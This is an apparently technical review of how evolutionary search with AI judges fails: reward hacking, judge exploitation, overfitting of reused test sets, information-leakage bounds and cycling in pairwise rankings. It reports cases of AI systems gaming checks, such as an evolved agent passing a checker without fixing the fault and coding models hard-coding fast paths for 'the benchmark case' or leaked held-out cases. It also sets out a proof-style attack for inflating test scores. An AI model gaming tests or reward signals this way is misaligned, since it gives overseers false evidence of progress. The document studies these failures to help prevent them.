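Specific checks can fail too. The Darwin Godel Machine paper, which describes a self-editing coding agent, documents an evolved agent that satisfied an automatic checker without fixing the fault it was meant to detect.

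### Are evolution strategies harder to fool?

Reward hacking may depend on the search method as well as the judge. Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies are less prone to it than reinforcement learning, and they repeat the claim in the ICML version of their paper. Their evidence comes from training the language model Qwen-2.5-7B to give concise answers, with a reward that depended on brevity and not on correctness.

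Evolution strategies were compared with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same question and reinforces those above the group's average. GRPO can include a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. This movement is measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same text. With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies never did this, even without a penalty. The averages below come from four runs per setting and exclude models that hacked the reward; σ is the size of the random changes to the weights.

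| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Meaningless output seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategies | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategies | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

The symbols were short, so the reward measured brevity correctly but did not measure meaning. Like the token count in the market experiment, it was an accurate score for the wrong trait, so this result is only indirect evidence about judges that make errors.

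Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for why evolution strategies may be less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning samples every token at random, so it has many chances to find a symbol that earns a high reward. Evolution strategies change the weights once per copy, and each copy then answers without further randomness. Evolution strategies also favour models whose slightly altered copies score well on average. Suppose a hacked model scores 1.0, but only one in ten of its altered copies keeps the trick and the others score 0.2. Its copies average 0.28, so it loses to a model that doesn't hack and whose copies all score 0.8.

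If the second explanation is right, averaging should protect only against fragile exploits, which small changes to the weights would break. A long-winded model usually stays long-winded after such changes, so a judge biased towards long replies would give all these nearby models high scores, and averaging would not help.

Later work also casts doubt on the neighbourhood explanation. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) tested 300 altered copies at each of several noise levels on Sudoku and Countdown. Larger changes hardly affected the average reward before training, but consistently lowered it after 100 rounds of training. So the trained models were not surrounded by equally good ones, at least at the larger noise levels. The study didn't look at hacking, so it weakens the explanation but not the original observation.

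The low KL divergence hasn't appeared in every experiment either. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks in a row with evolution strategies and with GRPO, using no penalty in either method. On the first task, evolution strategies changed the model's outputs slightly less than GRPO did, as in the earlier result. Over the full sequence, they caused more than twice as much change on other tasks relative to the task in training, though the effect varied widely between runs. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% under GRPO, but evolution strategies did better on a test of following instructions. Hoy and colleagues attribute the extra change to weights that have little effect on the task, which drift at random because the reward doesn't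 constrain them.

Evolution can find loopholes when it works on text instead of weights. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes. They searched for strategies that scored well under each set of rules, without asking for loopholes. With the same number of attempts, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the loopholes, evolutionary search 53%, and repeated sampling from the unchanged model 54%. Evolution therefore found no more loopholes overall than sampling, although its first discovery was more likely to be a loophole.

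The evolved strategies were also rated less feasible than those from reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues suspect that many relied on invented details about institutions. A language model simulated the outcomes, so if that suspicion is correct, some strategies gained fitness from invented details that the simulation counted as real, which would be judge exploitation in the strict sense. Overall, the evidence supports a narrow version of the original claim, that evolution strategies avoided one fragile exploit on one task.

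### Requirement lists, panels and frozen judges

Splitting a task into a list of requirements makes a judge more consistent and limits how much any single mistake can add to the score. It can't correct a mistake in the list, and anything the list leaves out doesn't affect selection. If the judge has the same bias on every requirement, adding more requirements doesn't make the score less biased.

Panels of judges have a similar limit. If k judges each have an error variance of σe², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then the panel's average score has an error variance of

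σe² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding judges shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. The figures below extend the earlier example, in which the evaluator picks the best of 100 variants, and the variance is 1 for both quality and each judge's error.

| Evaluator | Winner's quality | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five judges, independent errors | 2.29 | 0.46 |
| Five judges, errors correlated at 0.6 | 1.93 | 1.32 |
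| Unlimited judges, errors correlated at 0.6 | 1.98 | 1.19 |

When judges' errors are correlated, going from five judges to an unlimited number hardly helps. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that good panels of reward models reduce reward hacking, but that the hacking persists when the members share errors. Judges built from the same base model, or trained on the same human ratings, are likely to share many errors. Five such judges may also agree closely, and a designer could mistake that agreement for accuracy.

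JET (Teng and colleagues, September 2026) addresses bias directly by calibrating a judge on cases with known answers and then freezing it. After 20 rounds of development, the judge's average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.12 for unseen clothing purchases and 0.17 to 0.18 for the other goods.

The larger error did little visible damage. In all five runs that began with an unevolved program, the judge picked the candidate with the highest true reward. It scored the chosen programs at 0.75 on average, slightly below their true 0.78, and so showed no sign of the inflation that exploitation would cause. Because this result is based on true rewards, it is much stronger evidence than MADE's that a judge can safely guide evolution.

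This may not extend to matters of opinion. The shop's reward follows fixed rules about the product, its options and its price, and the calibrated judge had largely recovered those rules. The judge's code predicted rewards just as accurately with its language model switched off.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In a second series of five runs with a calibrated judge, the average true reward was 0.70, compared with 0.78 in the first series. The fixed scoring guide had also reached 0.70 in the first series, but the second series didn't include it for a direct comparison.

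The calibrated judge made a systematic error too. In a separate check of 500 purchases, it gave the 15 complete failures an average score of 0.40, when each should have scored 0. These failures were too rare to matter much, but a population that produced more of them could gain from the error.

Freezing the judge keeps its standard constant, but the population still moves away from the cases used for calibration. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that reward hacking gets worse as a model's outputs drift from the examples on which its judge was trained. Retraining the judge during the run would keep it up to date, but its errors might then evolve along with the population. It is safer to have people grade a sample of the top-scoring variants every few generations. Subtracting their grades from the judge's gives an estimate of the judge's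 error, e, which remains trustworthy as long as the human grades never influence selection.

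## Overfitting a test set that is used again and again

A score can mislead even when every mark in it is correct. Suppose the company drops its judge, so that no prompt can gain from the judge's bias, and tests its prompts on 100 old letters whose right answers it knows. Those letters are only a sample of what customers will send, and some prompts happen to suit that sample better than others. Selection favours those prompts, but their advantage disappears on new letters, a problem called *overfitting*.

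The effect can be large. Suppose 100 prompts would each answer 70% of all possible letters correctly. On a sample of 100 letters, a prompt's score has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If the prompts' results are independent, the top scorer will get about 81.5%, although it is no better than the rest. Marking the same letters again gives the same 81.5%, so averaging repeated marks, which reduces a noisy judge's errors, doesn't help.

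*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of AI agents that operate computers, includes an example of this overfitting. A coding agent looked for ways to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It had the results of six models and could revise its method after seeing the prediction error. Over 34 candidate methods, the error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the search never used, the error rose slightly, from 3.90 to 4.00. The error calculations were exact, but six models were too few to show whether a method would work on other models.

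### GPU programs tuned to their test cases

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied overfitting in programs for graphics processors (GPUs). Each of the 22 tasks, drawn from scientific computing and cryptography, was to make a working program run faster. In each round, a language model (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5) proposed a new version, which replaced the current one only if it scored higher. The score combined the program's speed on three fixed test cases and was zero if any output was wrong. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program on a case not used in the search, such as a different problem size.

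In 53 of 65 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured cases. Sixteen of those 53 speedups (30%) did not transfer to the held-out case, where the program gave wrong output or was less than 5% faster than the original. Nobody had asked the models to game the test, and the instructions called for code that worked with any parameter values.

The table gives one example of each type of failure. Speeds are multiples of the original program's speed.

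| Type | Example | Measured cases | Held-out case | Number of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected path | Sumcheck | 8.14 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Broken path | Lookup proof | 36.5 | Wrong output | 2 |
| Data-specific strategy | Sorting points into buckets | 6.87 | 1.02 | 3 |
| Benign | Number-theoretic transform | 1.40 | 1.01 | 2 |
| Leaked test case | Keccak hashing | 10.4 | 15.7 | 4, counted as transfers |

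A sumcheck is a step in some cryptographic proofs. The program multiplies entries from d tables, where d is a parameter. All the measured cases had d = 2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and left a slower general path for every other value. The held-out case had d = 3, so it took the slower path.

This kind of tuning can happen without an explicit branch. In another task, the same model rewrote a shared subroutine in a way that suited the measured cases. The held-out case used the subroutine five times as heavily, ran out of the processor's fastest storage and dropped to 0.34 times the original speed. The model never mentioned the held-out case in its reasoning over ten rounds.

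In the lookup proof, Gemini wrote separate code for two number systems. The measured cases used only one, so a wrong constant in the code for the other went unnoticed until the held-out test. In the bucket task, Gemini's program relied on the even spread of the measured data across the buckets. In the held-out data, a single bucket received about 38% of the traffic, and the work was concentrated there.

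In the benign failures, the improvements were real but could not show up on the held-out test. The new number-theoretic transform ran faster than the old one on small inputs, but on the large held-out input, memory speed limited both.

The test cases leaked because the instructions for three of the twelve cryptography tasks mistakenly named the held-out case. Four winning programs contained special code for that case and passed. Gallego counts these programs as transfers, so the 30% understates how often the search tuned programs to particular cases.

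To test whether the disclosure caused the special code, Gallego had each model attempt the three affected tasks again, once with the held-out case named and once with the name removed. Four of the nine programs contained special code when the instructions named the case, and all four instances disappeared when the name was removed. GPT-5.5 covered one task's held-out case without being told, because the case's value is a published standard, but it tuned every option and the program transferred.

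The effect on transfer is much less clear. Seven of nine programs passed the held-out test with the case named, and eight of nine passed without it named. Gallego highlights a task in which GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.31 times the original speed with the case named but only 0.68 times without. On the same task, the other two models failed with the case named and more than doubled the original speed without it. With only one search per condition, these differences may be due to chance.

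The main study has the same weakness. It used one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, and ran one search for each combination of task and model. Treating the wins as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 44% for the failure rate. Gallego repeated three of the searches. The first produced a program that again lost speed on the held-out case, but because of different special code. Another produced a program that again transferred, and the third found no improvement. The split between types is less certain than the total, because two language-model graders agreed on only 15 of 21 cases. The study also had no condition without selection, so it can't show how much of the special code the models would have written anyway.

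Other evolved programs show a similar pattern. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) used private tests to rescore programs that four evolutionary systems had written for programming contests. In 9 of 30 cases, the program had improved on the public tests but become worse on the private ones, although only three of them lost more than 200 rating points. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

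### What one bit per round gives away

Each round of Gallego's search gives a yes-or-no result for whether the challenger beat the incumbent. The result depends on which items are in the test, so it reveals one bit of information about them. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) and *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) worked out what happens when analysts choose each new analysis after seeing the results of the last. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit to one leaderboard many times.

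Gallego applies this theory to evolutionary search. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose one program before anyone draws the test items. If its score on a single item can vary by at most B, then the probability that its average on N random items exceeds its true average by more than r is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²). This is Hoeffding's inequality.
2. Now let the search run. Once its random choices are fixed, each new program depends only on the answers so far. There are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of k yes-or-no answers, and the search could propose at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs across all of them.
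3. That list of possible programs doesn't depend on the test items, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to every program on it. The probability that the test overrates any of them by more than r is at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ · exp(−2Nr²/B²).
4. Set this probability equal to β, the acceptable risk of error, and solve for r:

r = B · √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

With probability at least 1 − β, no program in the search is overrated by more than r. The margin r grows with the number of bits revealed, k, and shrinks with the number of test items, N.

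For ten rounds, three items and β = 0.05, the numerator is 11 × 0.693 + 3.00 = 10.62. Dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives r ≈ 1.33B. Scores can't vary by more than B, so this bound guarantees nothing. Reducing r to 0.1B takes about 530 items.

The actual searches revealed far more than one bit per round, because the models were given the speed on every measured case. If each speed counts as a 64-bit number, ten rounds reveal 1,920 bits, and the requirement rises to about 67,000 items. Even that many items would be enough only if the feedback stayed at three numbers per round. If the search returned a separate number for every item, k would grow in proportion to N, and adding items would not reduce r.

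A search can still avoid overfitting when the bound is this weak, because the bound covers even the worst possible search. Here, 37 of the 53 wins transferred. The bound also assumes that the items are a random sample, but each of these tasks had a small fixed set of cases.

Gallego also proves a matching lower bound, so no guarantee can be better by more than a constant factor. This result also assumes that programs can detect which kind of test item they are running. Formally, the items fall into m equally common groups, and however these groups are divided into three sets, some program scores σ above a baseline on the first set, σ below it on the second and exactly at the baseline on the third.

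The proof constructs an attack. It arranges the groups in pairs and, for each pair, compares the baseline program with one that does well on the first group and badly on the second. The result shows which of the two groups has more items in the test. After m/2 comparisons, the attacker assembles a program that does well on the more common group in every pair. Its true average is exactly the baseline, but if m is at most N/4, its expected score on the test is higher by at least

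(σ/8) · √(m/N)

The attack uses k = m/2 bits, so the inflation, like r, grows in proportion to √(k/N). With 48 items in 12 groups and σ = B/2, six comparisons guarantee an expected inflation of at least about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and in simulations it was about 14 points.

### Can prompts and weights detect test items?

GPU programs easily meet the assumption because they receive the problem's parameters when they run. A prompt can meet it if the model rewriting the prompt has seen the test items, because that model can copy questions and answers into the prompt. The optimiser's instructions in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) explicitly forbid this copying, even of real order numbers and company names.

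*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) looked for such copying and found that 16 of 19 prompts contained no eight-word sequence from the benchmark, though this check would miss paraphrases. For the 17 prompts that the optimiser changed, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 points on new ones. About a third of the gain did not carry over to the new examples, even though most of the prompts contained no copied text.

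One reason is that a prompt can overfit without detecting individual test items. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes an optimised prompt with the instruction that logic puzzles always have a definite answer. "Unknown" was the least common correct answer, so ruling it out raised the score on the other puzzles. The same instruction would lower the score on a set with more unknowns, so this prompt, like the bucket program, depends on the mix of the test data.

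If the rewriting model sees only overall scores, it can't quote the items, and the prompt can adapt to them only through those scores.

The program around a model offers more room to specialise. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) evolved the prompts, tools and control logic of an agent that works in a computer terminal. Its score on a changing subset of the training tasks rose from 0.505 to 1.000. It solved 28 of 41 held-out tasks, up from 25 before evolution. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but a gain of three tasks is far smaller than the rise in training score suggests.

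A model's weights can store an entire test set, but evolution by comparison gives them very little information about it. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning without Peeking*, evolved a small share of a model's weights by comparing average accuracy on 7,473 school mathematics problems. Each evaluation provides one bit, so 150 evaluations provide about as much information as 19 characters of plain text, which is too little for the weights to memorise the problems.

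For that search, the formula gives an r of about 8.5 percentage points at β = 0.05. On 1,319 separate test problems, the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 80.0% to 82.9% after 150 evaluations and to 83.6% after 300. These gains were real but too small to confirm with the bound.

Weights can still overfit by luck. A random change to a model helps with some questions and hurts with others, and selection favours the changes that happen to suit the test. But random changes are unlikely to produce the exact pattern of strengths and weaknesses that the attack requires, so the assumption behind the lower bound is much less plausible for randomly mutated weights than for code written by a model with access to the test cases.

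### Leakage from a whole population

With M variants in each generation, the amount revealed depends on how much of the result the selection rule uses. Labiad and colleagues count the possible outcomes of several selection rules, and *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2016) gives the logarithm of M! as the limit for a full ranking. The table extends these counts to T generations. Its figures are calculations for 20 variants over 25 generations with β = 0.05, not experimental results.

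| What selection uses | Bits revealed, k | k for M = 20, T = 25 | Items needed for r = 0.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which variant is best | T · log₂ M | 108 | 3,900 |
| Which half is better | T · log₂ (M choose M/2) | 437 | 15,300 |
| The full ranking | T · log₂ (M!) | 1,527 | 53,100 |
| Each variant's number of correct answers | T · M · log₂ (N + 1) | 9,137 | 317,000 |

The same count applies whether the variants are prompts, programs or merged models. Every row involves 500 evaluations. Using them to test one challenger per round would reveal 500 bits, so keeping only the best of a large generation leaks less. Scoring 500 variants that were all written in advance, then picking one, reveals only 9 bits and needs about 500 items. Leaking less also gives selection less information to work with.

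These counts assume that the model writing new variants receives only the outcome of selection. Many prompt optimisers also show it the individual failures, which reveal far more about the test set.

The item numbers are enough to guarantee that a search generalises, but a search with fewer items may also generalise. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026), scores on held-out data rose at every checkpoint of the evolutionary runs. One agent's score rose from 0.69 to 0.86 on a data-science coding benchmark with 900 held-out problems.

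### Building a held-out test that keeps its value

Hiding the held-out items offers little protection if a model can guess them. For example, standard cryptographic schemes use only a few moduli, so a program can include a special path for each. A problem size drawn from 100,000 possible values is much safer. Gallego proves that a program with special paths for L exact values can inflate its expected score by at most 2σL · √(μ/N), where μ is the probability of the most likely value. In two of the scientific tasks, GPT-5.5 had written special code for grid sizes that were powers of two, and held-out sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed it.

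The proof covers only programs that name exact values. A program can also treat whole ranges of values differently or depend on how the data are distributed, so the held-out test should change the data too. For the letter-answering prompts, the test should use letters about new problems rather than the old letters with new names.

The final test has to measure performance as well as correctness. All nine GPU programs with a neglected path gave correct output on the held-out case, but eight were slower than the original. Similarly, a prompt whose replies to unfamiliar letters are accurate but useless would pass a check for false statements.

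Instructions against overfitting are a weak safeguard. The sumcheck task required the program to read d at run time rather than hard-code it. The winning program did so, but then branched on its value. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the experimenters told the agents that there was a held-out set and that memorising the training data wouldn't help. In three runs with Claude, the error was still 1.6 to 2.0 times as high on the held-out data as on the training data, though part of that gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

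A held-out test loses value each time its result influences a decision. If the company rejects a winner after the final test and evolves another, the second search uses information from that test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that developers do the same when they keep only the changes that raise a public benchmark score. It recommends comparing that score with results on private tasks built by the same procedure, or on newly collected ones. *AIRA_2* (2026) chooses the final winner using separate data that the search does not use. Because that data influences the choice, an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality requires another untouched set.

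The held-out set must also be large enough to reveal a difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each scored 16 out of 24 on the development examples but differed by 8.3 percentage points on 120 held-out examples. The standard error of a score of 16 out of 24 is nearly 10 percentage points.

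## Cycling: when winning comparisons add up to no progress

A company without a test set for its prompts may rank them by comparing them with each other. Each new prompt can then beat the one before it while the population ends up where it started. This *cycling* is possible when the comparisons are intransitive.

Suppose a judge prefers prompt A's replies to B's 70% of the time, B's to C's 70% of the time, and C's to A's 70% of the time. Fitness is a prompt's average win rate against the current population, and a match between identical prompts counts as 50%. If copies of A make up 60% of the population and B and C 20% each, the fitnesses are:

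- A: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.50
- B: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.42
- C: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58

C is no better than the others overall, but it scores highest because it beats the majority. If each type reproduces in proportion to its fitness, its new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. That average is always 0.5, because every win for one prompt is a loss for another. After one generation, C has grown to 23.2%, B has shrunk to 16.8% and A still has 60%. Repeating the calculation gives these rounded shares:

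| Generation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| 11 | 14% | 19% | 67% |
| 16 | 7% | 48% | 45% |
| 22 | 15% | 74% | 10% |
| 28 | 54% | 42% | 4% |

C overtakes A in generation 6, B overtakes C in generation 16, and A overtakes B in generation 28. Each new leader beats the previous one 70% of the time, a lead of 147 Elo points. Adding up the three leads would put the final A about 440 points above the original A, enough to win 93% of their matches, but the two are the same prompt, so each would win half.

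The swings also grow, and in a small population they would soon eliminate a type. In a population of 20, C's 4% share in generation 28 would be less than one copy. If C died out, A would displace B and the cycle would stop until rewording produced something like C again.

### Noise, drift and forgetting

Three other processes can look like cycling, and one is noise in the judge's verdicts. A judge that decides each of the three comparisons by coin toss will produce a loop a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are loops. Repeating the comparisons distinguishes noise from cycling, because a random judge's win rates approach 50% while those in the example stay at 70%.

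Drift can also bring an old type back, for instance if the model that rewords the prompts tends towards one style. The old type would then also return in a neutral condition, where the experimenters choose survivors at random.

Forgetting is the loss of an ability that the current comparisons don't test. If no angry customers write for ten generations, the prompts may lose their instructions for dealing with them, and later prompts will handle angry letters worse than earlier ones did. This can happen even if the judge's preferences are transitive. Including angry letters in every round prevents forgetting, but it would not stop the cycle between A, B and C, because their win rates already cover every kind of letter.

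### What a single rating leaves out

A rating gives each variant one number, so ratings can only represent results that follow a ranking. To measure how much of a results table follows a ranking, we first subtract 50 from each win percentage to get a winning margin. Each variant's rating is the average of the margins in its row, counting its match with itself as zero. The difference between two variants' ratings is the transitive part of the margin between them, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

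In 2019, David Balduzzi and colleagues separated the transitive and cyclic components of games between AI agents, according to *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version called the Hodge decomposition. It adds a component for longer loops, and this component can appear only if some pairs are never compared.

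In the example, A has margins of 0, +20 and −20, which average zero, and so do B's and C's. All three ratings are therefore equal, and the entire table is cyclic. The ratings predict a 50% win rate for every pair, although one side actually wins 70% of the time.

Most real tables would contain some of each part. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. A's rating is then +6.7, and B and C are both rated −3.3.

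| Result | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +30 | +10 | +20 |
| B against C | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| C against A | +10 | −10 | +20 |

A is correctly ranked first on average, but the ratings predict that it will beat C 60% of the time, whereas C beats A 60% of the time. Playing more matches would make the ratings more precise but wouldn't correct this prediction. C wins its comparison with A, but a population that replaces A with C loses ten points of average strength.

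The balance between the two parts may change during a run. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues found in 2020 that strategies in real games are more cyclic among players of middling skill than among very weak or very strong ones. If that also holds for prompts, cycling is most likely partway through a search.

### How often language-model judges contradict themselves

Published rates of cycling range from zero to more than half, mainly because researchers count different things. In a strict cycle, A clearly beats B, B clearly beats C, and C clearly beats A. Broader counts include contradictions that involve ties, such as when a judge can't separate A from B or B from C but prefers A to C. The judge's preference in that case need not be a mistake, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

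Strict cycles are fairly uncommon. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini compared candidate solutions, and 89 to 98% of triples were transitive. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found no strict cycles among six judges, including GPT-5.4 mini, that ranked school texts and student essays. They showed every pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the verdict changed with the order, so position bias could not create a cycle.

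Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare the coherence of summaries from eight systems. Only 0.8 to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but between a third and half of the documents had at least one cycle. The second figure is much higher because eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a 2% rate averages about one cycle per document. The cycles were unevenly spread, however. On one document, 30.4% of Mistral-Small's triples were cyclic, which is more than coin tosses would produce on average.

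Counting ties raises the rates considerably. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for any contradiction within sets of answers. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 11.7% of sets of four and 24.3% of sets of five. The rates for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B were 32.4% and 54.7%. Most of the contradictions came from ties. Instead of declaring a tie whenever the two orders of presentation gave different verdicts, Wang and colleagues added up the probabilities the judge gave to each verdict across both orders. This reduced GPT-4o's rates to 2.8% and 6.0%.

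A judge is more likely to contradict itself when the candidates are close in strength. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% of tasks when three models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were nearly equal. These rates fall to 0.25% and 2.9% if win probabilities between 47.5% and 52.5% are no longer counted as ties. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21 to 23% of tasks in both cases.

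Brocai and Becker argue that contradictions between close candidates do little harm, because a ranking depends mostly on pairs that are far apart. In their data, a judge's consistency on distant pairs strongly predicted how well its ranking matched the human one, but its overall contradiction rate was not a reliable predictor. This is reassuring for leaderboards, but less so late in an evolutionary run, when most variants descend from the same few parents and nearly every comparison is a close one.

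Instructions to the judge have mixed effects. Among the near-equal models, GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 68 of 805 tasks when it only chose a winner and on 64 when it also had a checklist. Asking it to reason before choosing raised the number to 153, even though reasoning made it less sensitive to the order of the answers. With reasoning, a checklist and permission to declare ties, it was inconsistent on 193. Wang and colleagues likewise found that a reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B contradicted itself in 44.6% of sets of four, compared with 20.3% for the ordinary version.

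Most of these judges are small or old by late-2026 standards. In *Who can we trust?*, cycle rates rise sharply as a judge's estimated reliability falls, so the strongest current models may produce fewer cycles.

### Are the contradictions only noise?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain a model's choices. Seven models with public weights compared 50 items in each of four categories: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They compared each pair in both orders and under four wordings, with repeats.

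If the choices come from a single noisy ranking, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate over C should be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. The models broke this rule by more than noise could explain in nearly all cases, and they still broke it when the wording and order stayed fixed. Choices can break the rule without forming a cycle, as when A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time.

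Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. Suppose a judge ranks the prompts A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for tact and C, A, B for brevity, and applies each criterion to a different third of the letters. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of the letters. Every verdict is reasonable, and averaging over more letters won't remove the loop. The company has to decide how to weigh accuracy, tact and brevity against each other.

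### Whether a round robin repairs the ranking

A round robin compares every variant with every other. Researchers usually convert the results into Bradley–Terry ratings. Like Elo ratings, these predict wins from rating differences, but they are fitted to all the matches at once, so the order of play doesn't affect them. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* applied this method to 20 language models and compared the result with a ranking by human voters. The rank correlation was 96.4%, against 95.0% for a benchmark that compares every model with the same opponent. Both figures include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

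The benefit probably comes from the variety of opponents rather than the fitted formula. When all pairs meet equally often, Bradley–Terry ratings rank the variants in the same order as their total wins. Gupta and Kumar found that the two methods agreed equally well with human rankings under all four judges. They also eliminated every cycle by reversing as few verdicts as possible, which improved the ranking for one judge, worsened it for another and made no difference for the other two.

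Averaging over many tasks helps more. When the judge was called twice in each order for every task, the 20 models' overall win rates formed no strict cycle. With only one call per task, in a random order, there was a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. A prompt's fitness is also usually an average over many tasks, so cycles between whole prompts should be rarer than cycles on single letters.

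A stable ranking doesn't prove that the comparisons behind it are transitive. Pokharel and colleagues had three models of seven to eight billion parameters rank people by their need for housing or emergency care. Qwen's rankings varied least from one run to the next, but its pairwise comparisons contained the most cycles.

A round robin alone also doesn't stop an evolving population from cycling. If all the prompts in a 60/20/20 population play each other, most of the opponents are copies of A, so C wins the most matches and the population cycles exactly as before. Counting each type once would give A, B and C equal scores, but in a real population every prompt is worded differently, so someone has to decide which prompts belong to the same type.

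### Digital Red Queen

The most direct experiment on cycling with a language model uses a computer game instead of a judge. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game. Two or more programs, called warriors, run in the same 8,000-cell memory, where each can overwrite the others' instructions. The aim is to crash the other warriors and be the last one running. In each time step the surviving warriors share a fixed amount of fitness, so a warrior gains by staying alive and eliminating others.

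GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified the warriors, and a simulator ran the battles. In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of the human ones on average. After evolution, 89.1% of the human warriors lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average, because each search had produced a specialist that could handle its own target but not most others.

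The second experiment replaced the fixed target with a growing series of opponents:

1. Start with one human warrior.
2. Evolve a new warrior to defeat it.
3. In each later round, evolve a warrior to defeat the champions of the last K rounds, all fighting in the same memory.
4. Add the winner to the series and leave the older champions unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues repeated this from 96 different starting warriors with several values of K. To detect cycles, they looked for three champions from the same run where A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Increasing K from 1 to 10 reduced the total number of cycles by 77%.

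This is good evidence that a longer history reduces cycling, but some of the reduction follows from the design. With K at 10, selection directly rewards a champion for defeating its predecessors, and a series in which every champion beats all earlier ones can't contain a loop. The paper also doesn't estimate how many loops chance would produce among evenly matched warriors.

In a separate test of progress, the champions fought one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors, and the share they beat or tied rose over the rounds on average. One champion, which Kumar and colleagues present as a strong example rather than a typical one, beat or tied 84.5%. They call the opponents unseen but don't say whether the 317 include the 96 starting warriors. Any overlap would hardly matter, since each run began from only one of the 96.

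The share beaten or tied also rose when K was 1, the setting with the most cycles, so cycling didn't prevent progress. The results seem to have had a transitive part, which improved, and a cyclic part, which repeated. Separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, though not in code, which suggests that many were approaching the same general-purpose strategy.

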